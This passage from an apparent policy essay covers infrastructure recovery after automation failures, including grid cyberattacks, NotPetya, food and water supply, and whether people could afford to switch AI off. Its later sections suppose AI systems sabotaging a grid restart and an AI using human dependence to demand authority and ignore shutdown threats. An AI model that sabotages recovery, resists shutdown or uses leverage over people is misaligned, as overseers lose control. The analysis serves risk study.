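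Bringing in repair crews from elsewhere also depends on most of the country being undamaged. Utilities are well practised at recovering from local damage, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), and after large storms they bring in crews and equipment from thousands of miles away. The same study warns that a restoration plan may assume that a black-start route still works when it doesn't.

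### Ruined controllers in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged controllers at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity team, they mainly targeted remote terminal units, which let the grid company monitor and control a site from a distance. On most farms they uploaded firmware (the device's built-in software) with 240 bytes of nonsense where the program starts, so the unit crashed and restarted endlessly. On another manufacturer's units they deleted all the files.

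The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer control them remotely. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* explains that most industrial devices stay in their last known state when they lose communications. An executive at Dragos, a security firm that worked on the response, told SecurityWeek that some devices were too badly damaged to restore on site. The attack was a fairly mild test of the grid, which would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating, according to CERT Polska.

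A smaller attack the same day tested recovery more directly. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the attack, on a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. Attackers stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers never lost heat. A factory reset couldn't restore the controller the attackers had come in through, because they had corrupted its storage.

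Staff began recovery at about 7:30 and were lucky that it was not undone, because the attacker remained active in the network until about 10:10 and might have been able to stop the controllers again. Staff had first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. The resets erased the controllers' logs, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the attacker had got in. Staff may therefore have to choose between restoring a service quickly and keeping the evidence they would need to judge whether it is safe to trust.

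### Maersk's missing directory

The shipping company Maersk had plenty of backups in 2017 but nearly couldn't use them. On 27 June the NotPetya malware infected more than 60,000 of its PCs, according to Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, an account by a contractor on the rebuild. Maersk's former security chief, Banks, described what survived in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO*. The mainframes, Linux machines and storage network escaped, so the company could still recover data from backups, but the index to those backups was on an infected server and the internet-based phones were down.

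The most serious loss was Active Directory, the database that controls who can use which Windows systems. About 150 servers held copies and kept one another up to date, so any one could replace the rest (Bekker, 2018). NotPetya wiped all but one, which a power cut had taken offline.

Bekker gives the well-known version, in which the surviving server was in Ghana. Banks placed it in Lagos, Nigeria, as did Andy Powell, who also headed Maersk's security, in Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Both worked for Maersk, so they are probably right. The local administrator flew out with the surviving copy, and Maersk used it to rebuild its network.

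A little arithmetic shows how much Maersk relied on luck. Suppose each of the 150 servers is offline for 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and the outages are independent. The chance that at least one is offline when the malware strikes is

1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰,

or about 53 per cent. One copy that staff deliberately keep disconnected would do better than all 150, provided that it is recent and somebody has checked that it works.

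Accounts of Maersk's rebuild after NotPetya differ. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* gives ten days, while Deloitte gives five weeks for the "entire technology estate", so they probably describe different stages. Banks said Deloitte and IBM provided 10,000 extra people, but Deloitte mentions just over 130 of its own. Some of the outside staff studied the malware to keep it from infecting the new machines, and checked more than 1,200 new servers, according to Deloitte's *UK Impact Report*. The outside staff came from companies whose own computers still worked.

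### When the cure has the same fault

A disconnected backup may still be compromised. At a large Polish heat and power plant, where security software blocked the December attack, investigators found suspicious activity from March to July 2025 and again late in the year. They could not confirm that the same attacker was responsible. If an intruder has been inside for nine months, restoring a recent backup may also restore the intruder's access, and a backup old enough to be clean would lack nine months of legitimate changes.

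The tools for building software can be compromised as well. A compiler is a program that turns the source code programmers write into instructions a machine can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, describes a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the login program. When it is used to build a new compiler, it gives that compiler the same hidden behavior. Someone could read the source code of both programs, find nothing wrong, rebuild them and get the back door again.

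Programmers have found ways around this. David A. Wheeler's method is to build the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the source again, and check that the output matches the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden trick, the output should differ from it, unless the second compiler has the same trick. Volunteers have built a set of programming tools starting from a program of a few hundred bytes, which a person can check by hand. This is roughly a black start for software, though few companies could do it for all their systems in a crisis.

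Repair tools can cause the failure. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff had to fix many of them one at a time, and some organisations had stored the recovery keys for their encrypted disks on servers that had also crashed.

### Code that people have never read

If AI wrote the software, a clean copy is less reassuring. It shows that nobody has altered the code since its release, but not that the code was safe to begin with. Engineers can normally ask the designers what a strange line is for, or find somebody who once understood it, but with AI-written code there may be no such person. A second AI model could review the code, but the two might miss the same flaws if developers trained them in similar ways.

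Recovery is harder if repairs rely on AI. An accidental failure may take down the data centre that runs the repair model, leaving the model unavailable until the data centre is restored. If the failure was deliberate, the model may be working against the repairs.

How well people could check or replace software by hand depends heavily on the size of the program. Suppose a reviewer can check 200 lines an hour. A simple pump controller with 1,000 lines would take five hours to check, and an engineer could probably write a new one in a few days. A system with 10 million lines would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A hundred reviewers could finish in three months, but they might easily miss a deliberately hidden flaw. Essential services that run on small programs are therefore in a much better position than banks or logistics companies.

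People could also accept some help from an AI system they don't trust, if checking its work is much easier than doing it. For example, it could write a new valve controller and a mathematical proof that the valve always closes above a certain pressure. A small proof-checking program that people wrote and examined beforehand could verify the proof. The proof covers only the dangers that people thought to specify. People could instead use an older version written by humans, but it may lack security fixes or fail to run on newer equipment.

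### Damage caused by stopping

A stoppage can cause physical damage, so a software failure can lead to a shortage of parts. An aluminium smelter, for example, passes an electric current through cells of molten salt at about 960°C. The current separates out the metal and keeps the cells hot. Without power, the contents start to solidify within hours.

Alcoa's smelter in Portland, Australia, lost power for about five hours on 1 December 2016, after a fault on the transmission network. According to press reports, metal froze in many cells and output fell to roughly a third of normal or less. The restart lasted well into 2017, and the state and federal governments promised more than A$200 million in aid.

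Crews have to clear frozen cells and restart them a few at a time, often using molten salt from cells that are still running. At two cells a day, a smelter with 400 frozen cells needs 200 days. If every cell has frozen, crews first have to melt salt some other way.

Many of the outages in Spain in 2025 therefore lasted longer than a smelter can endure without power. Norsk Hydro's staff could run their smelters by hand after the 2019 cyberattack because the electricity stayed on. Without it, they could not have kept the cells hot, however skilled they were with the controls. Glass furnaces have a similar problem. A country can manage for months without new aluminium or glass, so this damage would mostly slow later rebuilding rather than threaten lives in the first weeks.

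### Salvage, swaps and reduced output

People could avoid some waits for new parts by repairing damaged equipment, bringing old equipment back into use, or taking it from places that no longer need it. A closed factory or data centre may have a transformer that suits a nearby substation. The US Department of Energy plans a programme of up to $375 million that would promote refurbishment, reuse and more standard designs. Jereza expects the programme to cut imports and waiting times by up to 10 per cent, which would shorten a four-year wait by less than five months.

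Salvage can achieve more when people are desperate. Lithuania sent Ukraine the parts of an entire disused power station to replace equipment that Russian attacks had destroyed. But moving them took most of a year, even with working roads and railways and help from other European countries.

Swapping parts between plants can quickly get more of them working. Suppose 100 identical plants each need five different components, and each component has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. About 17 plants would still have all five. If crews can move parts freely, they could assemble about 65 working plants from the surviving parts.

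This works only if the damage is scattered. If an attack ruins every controller of one model, no plant can run, even if the other four components are all fine. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* warns that similar configurations at many sites let attackers repeat the same attack, but they also let crews use the same spare parts and repair instructions everywhere. Two or three standard designs would probably be a better compromise than one or hundreds, since a single flaw would be less likely to disable every plant.

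Running at reduced output is the most useful of these options in the first days, because it needs the fewest parts. Grids usually have some spare capacity, and with many factories closed they would have less demand to meet. A substation that has lost one of its two transformers can often supply its most important customers through the other.

Some equipment can't run far below its normal output for long, though. Smelter operators can reduce the current for a while, or rotate power between groups of cells, but the cells still freeze if they stay short of power. A grid operator with only a third of the usual supply might have to choose between keeping a smelter hot and running hospitals and waterworks. It should almost certainly choose the hospitals and waterworks, even though the smelter may then take months to repair.

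## Could older methods feed and sustain today's population?

If a damaged grid takes months or years to repair, people will need food and water in the meantime. A century ago farmers relied on horses, manure and a lot of labour, but they fed far fewer people. Whether those methods could keep today's population alive depends mostly on how much has stopped working.

Losing automation alone would disrupt farming fairly little. A tractor without guidance software still ploughs, though the driver has to steer and wastes some seed and fuel on overlapping rows. Some newer machines may not start, but plenty of older ones would run.

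If electricity fails too, irrigation pumps, grain dryers, cold stores and filling stations stop. Farmers can still work the land with the fuel already in their tanks. Farming returns to something like its state a century ago only if supplies of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides also fail.

However, the mild case can turn into the severe one, because refineries and fertiliser plants are also highly automated. If staff can't run them by hand, farmers lose their supply of fuel and fertiliser as stocks run out. Being able to run a few hundred large plants manually may therefore matter more to the food supply than anything on the farm.

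### How many people depend on fertiliser?

Plants need nitrogen but can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78 per cent of the air. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) describes how the Haber–Bosch process solved this problem. The process uses an iron catalyst, high temperature and high pressure to combine nitrogen with hydrogen, making ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser. The hydrogen usually comes from natural gas.

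Erisman et al. estimated that synthetic fertiliser fed 44 per cent of the world's people in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* At the 2008 share, it would have fed 3.5 billion people in 2015 and would feed about four billion today. Our World in Data adds that several published estimates give a similar share.

Four billion people would not necessarily starve if the fertiliser plants stopped. Farmers feed about a third of the world's cereals to animals, and people could eat much of that grain themselves. Soil also holds some nitrogen from earlier years, and soybeans take their own from the air. But the figure is a good reason to doubt that farmers could supply everyone's current diet without synthetic nitrogen.

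### What would happen to harvests?

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate. It models a worldwide loss of electricity that stops most industry. It covers maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

The researchers divided the world's farmland into small grid cells and fitted a statistical model of how yields vary with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They included climate and soil in the model to avoid attributing the effect of a good climate to fertiliser. They then lowered the inputs in the model and calculated the resulting yields.

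In the scenario's first year, farmers still have tractors and fuel. The world's diesel stocks are about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent, and farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Electric irrigation has stopped, and farmers have only leftover fertiliser and pesticides, about a tenth of the normal amount. From the second year, the machines, synthetic fertiliser and pesticides are gone. Farmers work their fields with cattle, whose manure is the only added nitrogen.

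| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Yields in Africa would fall by only about 26 per cent on average over the two phases, because many farmers there use few industrial inputs. In the second phase, yields would fall by almost 48 per cent in North America and Oceania, and by 75 per cent or more in some heavily industrialised farming areas. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was an overall loss of 60 per cent.

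Moersdorf and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger than their model predicts, because they had no suitable data on seeds, tools or farmers' knowledge. Most maize, for instance, grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year, and seed saved from those plants does worse. The model also gave the odd result that rice yields rise without pesticides.

These are also yields per hectare, so they don't measure how much land farmers could work. Moersdorf and colleagues calculated how many cattle the land would need, but their model doesn't account for a shortage of trained animals. If farmers had only half the animals they needed, some fields would grow nothing.

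In newer work from the same group, *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024) argue that broken supply chains could bring down industry worldwide after a nuclear war, including in places that were not bombed. Countries with undamaged farms would then also run short of inputs, which would make the second phase more likely.

### Horses, oxen and farm workers in the United States

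The US is a useful test case because it farmed mostly with horses and mules around 1920 and hardly uses them now. The table gives round figures. One column scales the 1920 numbers of workers and animals to today's cropland, and the last scales them to today's population.

| | US around 1920 | US today | 1920 methods on today's cropland | 1920 ratios for today's population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 106 million | 340 million | 340 million | 340 million |
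| Harvested cropland | 145 million ha | 125 million ha | 125 million ha | 465 million ha |
| Farm workers | 13 million | 2.6 million | 11 million | 42 million |
| Horses and mules | 25 million | About 7 million | 22 million | 80 million |

The last column is impossible because the US has far less than 465 million hectares of good cropland. The column based on existing land is more realistic. It requires about 11 million workers, or 6 to 7 per cent of the labour force, which would be a huge but conceivable change in an emergency.

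Whether US farmland could feed 340 million people by older methods depends heavily on how far yields would fall without modern inputs. A person can live on roughly 0.7 kg of grain a day, so the country would need about 87 million tonnes a year. It normally grows more than 400 million tonnes of maize and wheat, most of it for animals, fuel and export. If yields fell by half, the harvest would still be more than twice what people need. In 1920, however, farmers grew only about 100 million tonnes, and their horses and mules ate the produce of roughly a quarter of the cropland.

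Horse numbers would grow slowly, because each year's growth is limited by the size of the existing herd. Wild horses on US public land can increase by up to 20 per cent a year. At that rate, 7 million horses would become 22 million in a little over six years, and at 10 per cent they would take 12 years. The last foals would need about three more years before they could do much work. Many of today's horses are ponies or light riding horses rather than draft horses.

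Cattle are a better option at first. The US has about 87 million of them, and people can train an adult animal to do simple work in weeks or months. Oxen are slower than horses, but the country wouldn't have to breed a herd from scratch. People would have to avoid slaughtering the animals they needed for work, which could be difficult if they were hungry. The country would also need yokes, ploughs and millions of people who could handle oxen. Some of North America's roughly 400,000 Amish people still farm with horses and make the equipment, so the knowledge isn't lost, but each of them would have to teach many others.

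The first year's diesel is therefore valuable mainly because it gives people time to prepare. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest using that year to build wagons and tools and to learn new ways of managing pests and soil. If a government let drivers burn the diesel on ordinary journeys, it would lose much of that time.

### Cuba after 1990

Cuba is probably the closest real case of a mechanised farm system losing its inputs. It had relied on the Soviet bloc for machinery, fuel and fertiliser, and imported about half its food, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*. When the bloc collapsed, Cuba's foreign trade fell by 80 per cent.

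Early in the crisis, the Cuban government idled 10,000 tractors at livestock and forestry farms and replaced them with oxen and horse carts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cuba Idles Tractors Due to Fuel Shortage*. It exempted sugar cane, the main export crop. In *The Greening of Cuba*, Rosset (1994) describes meeting a state farm manager who had opposed ploughing with oxen and accepted it only because fuel, tractor parts and tyres had almost disappeared.

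*The legacy of Fidel Castro* (Marginal Revolution, 2007) quotes the historian David Edgerton, who wrote that the number of oxen in Cuba rose from 163,000 in 1990 to 380,000 in the late 1990s, replacing 40,000 tractors. That is more than five extra oxen for each tractor. If the higher figure refers to 1998, the herd grew by only about 11 per cent a year, even with a government programme to breed and train oxen.

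Oxen did not prevent a severe food shortage in Cuba. Farm output had fallen 54 per cent by 1994, according to a source quoted in SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace*. *The nutrition transition in Cuba in the nineties* reports that the food energy available per person fell from 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 to 1,940 in 1993. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* gives a slightly lower minimum of 1,863.

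The quality of the diet also fell. Sugar rose to 28 per cent of food energy, while fat and animal protein became scarce. Nearly 50,000 people developed a nerve disease that damaged their eyesight. In a 1993 survey of Havana and Pinar del Río, 35 per cent of women of childbearing age were anaemic. Nationally, the share of babies with a low birth weight rose from 7.3 to 9 per cent. The government gave vitamin and mineral supplements to the whole population.

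Even so, Cuba avoided a mass famine. In *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden*, Franco, Bilal and colleagues found from repeated surveys that adults in the city of Cienfuegos lost an average of 5.5 kg. Deaths from infectious disease increased, but the age-adjusted overall death rate continued to fall slowly. Deaths from diabetes and heart disease fell sharply after the crisis, which the researchers link to the weight loss.

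Cuba also kept much that a global failure would take away. Its trade fell by 80 per cent, but it still imported food, sold sugar, seafood and citrus fruit, and received foreign currency from tourists and from relatives abroad. Rodríguez-Ojea and colleagues report that health spending per person grew by 34 per cent over the decade. Franco and colleagues stress that the decline was slow and that people kept going to work and school. The case therefore shows that a well-organised country can survive a partial loss of all industrial inputs, but not whether it could survive a sudden and complete one.

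Cuba had returned to older farming methods before, but doing so again was still difficult. Gulf Today's *Oxen and horses put back to work in Cuba* (2019) reported that the municipality of Los Palacios had 780 pairs of oxen during a fuel shortage, and that this wasn't enough. By mid-2026 some homes and businesses had gone up to 70 hours without electricity, and a litre of diesel cost about half the average monthly public-sector wage, according to Diario Libre's *Del tractor al buey* (2026). Farmers were ploughing with oxen again. CiberCuba's *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (2026) reported that planting was only 70 per cent complete at the end of April, and that brigades were sowing and fertilising by hand because crop aircraft had no fuel.

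### Food in store and how to move it

Yield losses don't affect what people eat until the next harvest, which may be most of a year away. Until then, people live on stored food. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's food reserves would last four to seven months at normal use. If people cut use to 60 per cent of normal, mainly by feeding less grain to animals, the reserves would last roughly seven to twelve months. A failure just after a region's harvest would therefore be much easier to survive than one just before it.

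The US is far better supplied than most countries. Even in early September, when its maize stocks are lowest, it holds roughly 100 million tonnes of maize and wheat. At 0.7 kg per person a day, this would last about 14 months. In December, after the maize harvest, it holds several times as much. A country that imports most of its grain could face shortages within weeks if ships stopped arriving.

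*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the opposite disaster, in which the US loses all its crops but keeps its infrastructure. It concludes that large reserves would give the country more time to scale up other ways of making food. In a correlated automation failure, the food may exist, but people may struggle to reach it because most of the grain is in Midwestern silos and city shops hold only a few days' worth of food.

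Moving enough grain to keep the whole US population alive would take only a small share of the country's diesel. People would need about 240,000 tonnes of grain a day, or some 9,500 lorry loads. If each lorry drove 1,500 km and came back, they would burn around 10 million litres of diesel a day, less than 2 per cent of what the country normally uses. The diesel already in storage would last for years at that rate, though farms and generators would need some of it too. Railways could move the same grain with less diesel.

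A low manual throughput could be enough if people use it for the right loads, but organising that is the difficult part. Somebody has to find drivers, get fuel out of tanks without mains power, decide which town each lorry goes to, and prevent theft along the way. People also have to mill the grain or be told how to cook it whole. A diet of almost nothing but maize causes pellagra, a vitamin deficiency that can kill, unless people treat the grain with lime as Mexican cooks do.

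In Cuba, food distribution has failed badly even where farmers still have food to sell. Gomez (2026), in *Widespread Hunger in Cuba*, relays reporting that an ear of maize costs 30 pesos in the field and 200 to 250 in Havana. A return trip to the capital takes about 80 litres of diesel and, according to one lorry driver, costs over 200,000 pesos. In a survey that August, eight in ten Cubans said they had skipped at least one meal a day. Transport only partly explains the hunger, because Cuba's harvests had also been shrinking for years. Hernandez (2026), in *Cuba's Food System Faces Collapse*, describes horse-drawn carts and modified bicycles replacing the formal delivery network.

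### Water and medicines

Food isn't the first thing to run out. The table gives rough endurance times for individuals and for typical stocks.

| Need | Rough endurance time | Older or simpler substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | About 3 days without any; a day or two in many town water towers | Wells, rivers, hand pumps |
| Water treatment chemicals | Days to weeks of stock at a waterworks | Boiling, sand filters, household bleach |
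| Dialysis | One to two weeks without treatment | Very little |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Weeks to months of supply at home, then days to weeks | Insulin from animal pancreases |
| Food | One to two months without any; much longer on short rations | Stored grain |

Water is much harder to deliver than grain because people need so much more of it. Aid agencies plan for about 15 litres per person a day for drinking, cooking and basic washing. A city of a million people would need about 600 lorry loads of water a day, compared with 28 of grain. Delivering water by lorry is practical for a few neighbourhoods but not for every city at once, so people would have to get the local pumps running or move closer to water.

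Water and sewage systems use only a few per cent of a country's electricity, so a partly restarted grid, or generators at the main pumping stations, could supply most of what they need for pumping and treatment. Older technology also worked fairly well. In the nineteenth century, steam engines pumped city water, and slow sand filters, which need no electricity or chemicals, removed most of the germs. Building enough filters for a modern city would take months, though, and until then people would have to boil their water, which uses a lot of fuel.

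Sewage may be the greater danger. If lift stations stop, it overflows into streets and rivers, and people who have lost their tap water may be drinking from the same rivers. Cholera would spread only if someone brought it in, but other diarrhoeal diseases are always present and are especially deadly to hungry children.

Older methods of making medicines mostly fail because they can't produce enough. Before factories made insulin with engineered microbes, they extracted it from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle. By one common estimate, supplying one person took about 70 pigs a year. The US has roughly two million people with type 1 diabetes, who would need about 140 million pigs a year, slightly more than the country normally slaughters.

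Small groups could keep some patients alive with improvised medicine. In Shanghai during the Second World War, Eva and Victor Saxl used a textbook and a borrowed laboratory to make insulin from water buffalo pancreases, which kept a few hundred people with diabetes alive. But most people who depend on insulin or dialysis would need the modern supply back within weeks, even if food were plentiful.

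### Would 90 per cent of Americans die?

Witnesses have repeatedly told the US Congress that an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack could kill nine in ten Americans within a year. This is the best-known estimate of deaths from a long blackout. An EMP is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, and it can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area.

The figure of 90 per cent dead after a year comes from William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which 25,000 people are left in New York City. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* describes a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008 at which Representative Roscoe Bartlett said he had read an advance copy. Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), whether the novel's figures were realistic. Graham replied, "We think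 that is in the correct range", according to High Frontier's *First Truths* (2016).

Graham also said that the country had no experience of losing its infrastructure with a population of 300 million. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could support around 30 million people, a tenth of the population. Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, gave a much wider range, from tens of millions of deaths to "perhaps a great deal more", and compared the result to living with the technology of the 1880s.

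Later versions of the claim repeated the 90% figure without mentioning the novel. Pry (2014), in written testimony urging Congress to pass a bill to protect the grid, said that a natural or nuclear EMP could kill "9 of 10 Americans through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". The Washington Examiner's *Congress warned North Korean EMP attack would kill ‘90% of all Americans’* (2017) reports that witnesses told another House hearing in October 2017 that an indefinite blackout could kill "up to 90 percent". This claim is nearly impossible to refute, since any lower number would fit "up to". Sceptics have had less attention, though KTRH's *Congress Warned About EMP Attack* (2017) quotes one who could not see how the deaths would reach that level.

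The historical comparison doesn't support the 90 per cent figure very well. The US had between 50 and 63 million people in the 1880s and exported a lot of food. In 1920 it had 106 million, nearly a third of today's population, while still farming mainly with horses and using very little synthetic nitrogen. But those Americans already had the animals, tools and skills, and far more of them lived near their food. A population that lost its grid overnight would have none of those advantages.

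The comparison also covers the wrong period. The number of people the land could support after several harvests is a poor guide to how many would die in the first year, when most would depend on stored grain, local water and whatever transport still ran. For 90 per cent to die, people would have to move almost none of the food the country already had and go a year without restoring even a small share of its electricity. Even the highest estimate of deaths in North Korea's famine in the 1990s is about 16 per cent of the population over several years.

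A year with no grid power anywhere and no foreign help could still plausibly kill tens of millions of Americans. Dirty water and violence over food might kill more of them than poor harvests would. The warning is therefore worth taking seriously, even without accepting its number. But the scenario requires a year-long blackout, and an accidental automation failure would probably leave most generators and transformers intact, as the 2025 grid collapses in Spain and Chile did. A blackout that long is more likely if AI systems keep sabotaging the restart, in which case people would also have to protect grain lorries and water pumps from those systems.

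## Could people afford to switch the AI off?

Switching AI systems off would be the obvious response if they were sabotaging the restart of a grid, but it becomes a worse option as people come to rely on AI for things they can't go without. It is often a good option when people rely on the AI less. A company whose chatbot misbehaves, for example, can disconnect it and lose very little.

### From Turing to "a little gear"

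In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) quotes this passage. His point was that people should feel humbled even if this worked. In another lecture from about that time, he said he expected machines to take control eventually, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

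The objection about dependence appears as early as the novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a treatise argues that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every machine at once, along with all machine-made food and the knowledge to build more machines.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener also cited Butler, but was more worried about timing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may learn too late when to turn it off. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner can switch it off at any time, but could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Dependence can build up in a similar way, because each task that a company hands over saves money, and nothing alerts the company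 when it can no longer go back.

The bleakest version comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

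In Kaczynski's account, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, not because they deliberately hand over power or lose it in a revolt. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and they depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". This can happen even if no machine has goals of its own. The argument gives a reason to think that people would need some machines, but not that they would need the particular ones they wanted to switch off.

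Politicians still express Turing's idea more confidently than he did. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that people will "always have something to stop them", which he called "a little gear". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed his support for a kill switch and said advanced AI needs a robust one.

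Nobody seems to have settled what it would be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the design of an off switch as an open research question, along with who should control it and whether a version covering only the US would be a useful start. Experts were still considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it, according to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

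### What the claim requires

The claim that people can always switch AI off holds only if they can stop the systems, bear the loss, and run what remains. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Even if people could stop the systems, they would still have to bear the loss and run what remains.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule surgery. If it switches the AI off, it may have to cancel that week's operations, a loss it can probably bear. But it also needs somebody who can draw up the schedules for the following weeks. A hospital might cope with one of these problems and not the other.

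Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system and still struggle to do so because it has no workable alternative. They consider delegation reversible only if people could take the work back in practice.

Lawmakers have noticed part of this problem. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes another clause, which would have required them to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause is sensible, but it would have applied to developers, who can't make a customer's waterworks keep manual controls.

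Dependence also changes when it makes sense to use the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* models a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot whose goal is to serve the human has no reason to disable it, because a rational human presses the switch only when that improves matters. The model assigns a value of zero to switching the robot off. But if people depend on the robot, switching it off harms them by some amount *D*, and a rational human will tolerate any smaller harm from leaving it on. A robot that never disabled its switch could then still do a great deal of damage before anyone pressed it.

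### How much would stop in late 2026?

For most of the economy, *D* still looks fairly small. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

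Agents, which act on their own, are less common. In a Deloitte survey of companies worldwide that already use AI, almost a quarter used agents at least moderately (cited in Jackson, 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*).

These figures measure use, not dependence. Someone who has a chatbot tidy up their emails every day would hardly miss it, but a company that relies on a single agent to approve every invoice might stop paying its suppliers if that agent were switched off. Still, most employees don't use AI daily and could presumably do most of tomorrow's work without it. Water, power and payments run mainly on ordinary automation, so switching off every computer would be a disaster, but nearly all the pumps would keep running if only the chatbots and agents were switched off.

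AI companies probably depend on AI the most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

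So people at both companies still do much of the work, and most of them did all of it themselves a few years ago. A shutdown would slow AI research a lot, but that might be the purpose of the shutdown. The answer could change quickly, though, as OpenAI's figure has risen from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent.

A country that switches off its AI alone is also at a disadvantage to rivals that keep theirs. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The title comes from a warning about superintelligences created in the US. No country may therefore want to switch off first, even if the whole world could easily bear the loss together.

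### A threat that hurts the people making it

An off switch can be useful even if nobody presses it, because an AI system that expects people to switch it off for misbehaving has a reason to behave. Suppose a system demands more authority and people threaten to switch it off. The table gives invented losses in arbitrary units.

| | While people have a fallback | After they lose it |
|---|---|---|
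| Cost to people of giving in | 20 | 20 |
| Cost to people of a shutdown | 5 | 500 |
| Cost to the AI system of a shutdown | 100 | 100 |

If people have a manual fallback, they lose less from shutting the system down than from giving in to it, so their threat to shut it down is credible. Without a fallback, the switch works just as well and the system would lose just as much, but people would lose 25 times as much from using the switch as from giving in, so a system that takes this into account can ignore the threat.

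People could instead threaten to risk a shutdown. A 4 per cent chance of one gives them an expected loss of 20, the same as giving in, so they could plausibly accept that much risk. But the system's expected loss would be only 4, so the threat would deter only very small demands.

The system could also keep making demands. People who consider one demand at a time might give in 25 times before their total losses matched those from a shutdown. By then the system would have far more authority, and the losses from a shutdown would probably exceed 500.

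If people can't replace the system, it might even threaten to stop working until they give it what it wants.

This assumes that the AI system has something to lose and can predict what people will do. If it has no goals, people can't deter it, and only their own losses from switching it off matter. People may also be more willing to bear losses than the table implies. In 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19. But they kept food, water and power running, which a country without a fallback couldn't do.

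### When the switch hits more than the AI

People might also have to switch off much more than the AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND examined three last resorts against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. He chose options that the US might be able to use quickly and alone, and left out local ones such as cutting power to data centres.

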